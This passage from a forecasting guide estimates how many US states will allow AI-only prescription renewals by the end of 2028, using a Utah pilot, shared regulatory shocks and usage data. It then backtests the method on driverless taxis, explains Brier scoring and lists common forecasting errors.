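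Texas, Wyoming and Arizona get the 40% annual rate from ride-hailing, or 64% over two years. That may be too high for Texas, where Manatt Health found no public sign that anyone had used the sandbox by mid-2026. Arizona moves up from the silent group because Doctronic has already talked to its regulators. Seven other states (Florida, Kansas, Kentucky, Missouri, North Carolina, Ohio and West Virginia) have sandboxes that were not designed for AI, and they get 10% a year. Hooper Lundy also lists Delaware among the states with sandbox frameworks, but Delaware was still drafting its bill in mid-2026, so it is counted here among the remaining 39 states.

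At 5% a year, each of those 39 states has about a 10% chance of changing its rules by the end of 2028. If a state does, a company has perhaps a 40% chance of launching there in the time left, so the chance of a launch by the end of 2028 is about 4%. The one-third chance of full review ending is based on a single case, Utah, where eleven months has apparently not been enough to end it.

### Shocks that hit every state

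The calculation so far treats states as independent, but the FDA could stop AI refills everywhere by deciding that a refill system is a medical device that needs its clearance. According to *The Clinician's Veto*, FDA guidance from January 2026 places autonomous agents under the agency's regulation. The agency has not intervened in Utah so far, so a 5% chance that it stops these services by the end of 2028 seems reasonable.

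A serious injury could have a similar effect. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article in which Jaiswal and colleagues found no evidence in Doctronic's public materials that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on its list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. Reviewers also flagged 13 renewals in which both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. This forecast uses a 10% chance, also a judgement, that a publicised injury leads every participating state to restore full review or end its programme. States don't always react that strongly. For example, Arizona suspended Uber after the death in Tempe but did not change its rules.

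In the other direction, there is a 2% chance of a federal law that opens every state. Under that law, about 12 states would be past full review by the deadline, a third of the 37.5 launches.

| States on December 31, 2028 | If states were independent | With shared shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% |
| 3 | 23% | 19% |
| 4 or more | 16% | 15% |

The average falls only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.1, but the chance of zero more than triples. The shocks also make high counts more likely, such as 12 states, which would have been practically impossible if states were independent. The last column is the forecast, and its most likely result is two states.

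### From states to people and refills

States differ so much in size that the number of states is a poor measure of the number of patients. Multiplying each state's population by its chance in the second pass and adding the results gives about 18 million people, or 5% of Americans, living where an AI can renew a prescription on its own. Texas accounts for about two of those five percentage points, although its chance is only 21%. The share is 1% if Utah is the only such state, and a little over 3% if Arizona also counts.

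Actual use is far smaller. Data that Doctronic gave the state show 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and Nonalgorithmic reported them. Use was therefore roughly 0.9 requests and 0.2 completed renewals a year per 1,000 Utah residents. At the same rates, 18 million people would make about 16,000 requests a year, and the AI would complete about 4,000.

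The figure for completed renewals is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier results, in which a first doctor had already approved 655 renewals after five months. "Completed" must mean something narrower, perhaps that the AI finished the request without referring it to a doctor. By that count, at most two groups of drugs could have reached 250.

Use per person could easily grow tenfold by 2028 if a pharmacy chain or an insurer adopted the service, or it could stay where it is. This is more uncertain than most of the launch chances, so anyone forecasting how many patients will use AI refills should spend most of their effort on Utah's monthly figures.

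### Changing the method for a robotaxi

A robotaxi forecast should count metropolitan areas, because the company maps and staffs one city at a time. A large, warm city in a permissive state has about a 66% chance of a launch each year, or 88% over two years. A small state that nobody has mentioned might have a 5% chance each year, or about 10% over two years.

The forecaster cannot simply add these chances, because companies have a limited number of cars and crews. Suppose the chances for all cities add up to eight launches in a year, but the companies' fleet plans allow only five. The forecaster should scale the chances down to total five, taking most of the reduction from the less profitable cities.

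Permission and launch are also linked, since a legislature is most likely to change the law when a company is ready to start. For New York State outside the city, the earlier estimate was a 7% chance of legalisation by the end of 2027. If the chance of launch after legalisation is 40%, the chance of service during 2028 is nearly 3%. Using the average 10% launch chance instead would give 0.7%, which is probably too low.

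### Changing the method for a chatbot

A chatbot usually launches in every state on the same day, so the forecaster starts with fifty states and estimates how many will lose it. A specialised therapy app, for example, faces laws restricting AI therapy in seven states. About 10% of the remaining states passed such a law in 2026. At that rate, about eight more would do so by the end of 2028, for a total of fifteen. If the app has a 50% chance of withdrawing from each of those fifteen, it would remain available in about 42 states.

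But one company makes all fifteen decisions, probably in much the same way, so it is more likely to end up in about 35 states or in all fifty than in 42. Use would fall less than availability. If the fifteen states hold 30% of the users, half of those users lose the app, and three quarters of those who lose it switch to another chatbot, fewer than 4% of all users stop using AI for this purpose. A general chatbot would probably stay available in every state, so the only useful forecast would be about how people use it.

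### Testing the method on driverless taxis

A backtest applies a forecasting method to a past date, using only what people knew then, and compares the result with what happened. In this example, the date is the end of 2018 and the question is in how many states a driverless taxi service would open to the public.

A forecaster at the time could not have used the 10% and 66% rates, which come from later launches, but could have used the 40% a year from the history of ride-hailing, a popular service that state law kept out. Robotaxis need fleets and depots, so half of that, 20%, would have been a sensible guess. The number of states that allowed driverless operation was at least five and presumably below the 23 of June 2023, and the ten used here is an assumption.

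| By the end of | Forecast from 2018 | States where service had opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5.9 | 3 |
| 2025 | 7.9 | 5 |

The method's forecasts were too high every time because it assumed that the cars were ready when they weren't. Relying on company announcements would have made the error worse. General Motors, which owned Cruise, had told investors in late 2017 to expect a robotaxi service in 2019, but Cruise's service opened in June 2022. Giving even odds that no company would have a working car before the end of 2020 cuts the first forecast to 1.8, though it is easy to choose those odds in hindsight. The refill forecast has the opposite difficulty, because the software works well enough to launch and the review is the slow step.

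The method did better at predicting where service would start. Waymo had begun charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018 with an operator in the car, which made Arizona the obvious first state. Sorting states only by strictness would have led a forecaster to underestimate California. Putting it in a strict group at 5% a year would have given it a 19% chance of service by the end of 2022, but it was the second state to get service.

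The backtest also shows that the method allows for launches but not closures. When Cruise stopped its cars in October 2023, the number of states with a service running fell from three to two. Closures matter for the AI refills question because a service counts only if it is running on the last day. The second pass accounts for closures through Utah's 65% and the shared shocks.

### Scoring a forecast

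The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The backtest gives each of its ten states a 36% chance of having service by the end of 2020. Arizona had service by then, so its squared error is (0.36 − 1)², or 0.41. The other nine did not, so each has a squared error of 0.36², or 0.13. The score is the average of the ten, 0.158. Halving every chance to 18%, to allow for cars that might not be ready, raises Arizona's squared error to 0.67 but lowers the others to 0.03 each, and the score improves to 0.096.

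One set of ten states can't show that the second forecaster was more skilled. Nearly all ten outcomes happened because the cars weren't ready, so they amount to little more than one test. A meaningful comparison needs each forecaster's scores on many questions with different causes. Each row of the refill table can also be scored as a separate yes-or-no event in 2029.

### Common errors and how to spot them

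| Error | Sign that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying over a large percentage from a tiny base | The source gives no starting level, or the same rise applied to a common service passes 100% | Out-of-state mental health telehealth rose 1,680%, which was under one point of all visits |
| Comparing with states that the rule also affected | The comparison states change on the same date, or one company serves both groups | Waymo stopped freeway rides in Arizona on the day of California's order |
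| Applying old delays to fast-improving AI | The old wait ended when the technology improved, without any change in the rule | Arizona allowed driverless cars five years before it had a driverless taxi service |
| Using a rate from a later stage | The cases behind the rate already had permission | The 15% for silent states in the first pass |
| Trusting a company's timetable | Somebody else controls the next step | Doctronic's automated refills need Utah's approval |
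| Treating one decision as many | A single agency or company could change several states together | An FDA ruling on refill software |
| Mixing stages of use | Two totals for the same service don't agree | 2,317 refill requests, but fewer than 600 completed |

Old delays can overstate or understate new ones. Arizona's wait overstates the delay for AI refills, because the refill software existed before the permission, and better models may make some steps faster. But better models do not speed up steps that depend on patients. In Utah, for example, how long doctors' checks last depends on how many people ask for refills. A forecaster should therefore break an old delay into its parts and shorten only those that better software would speed up.
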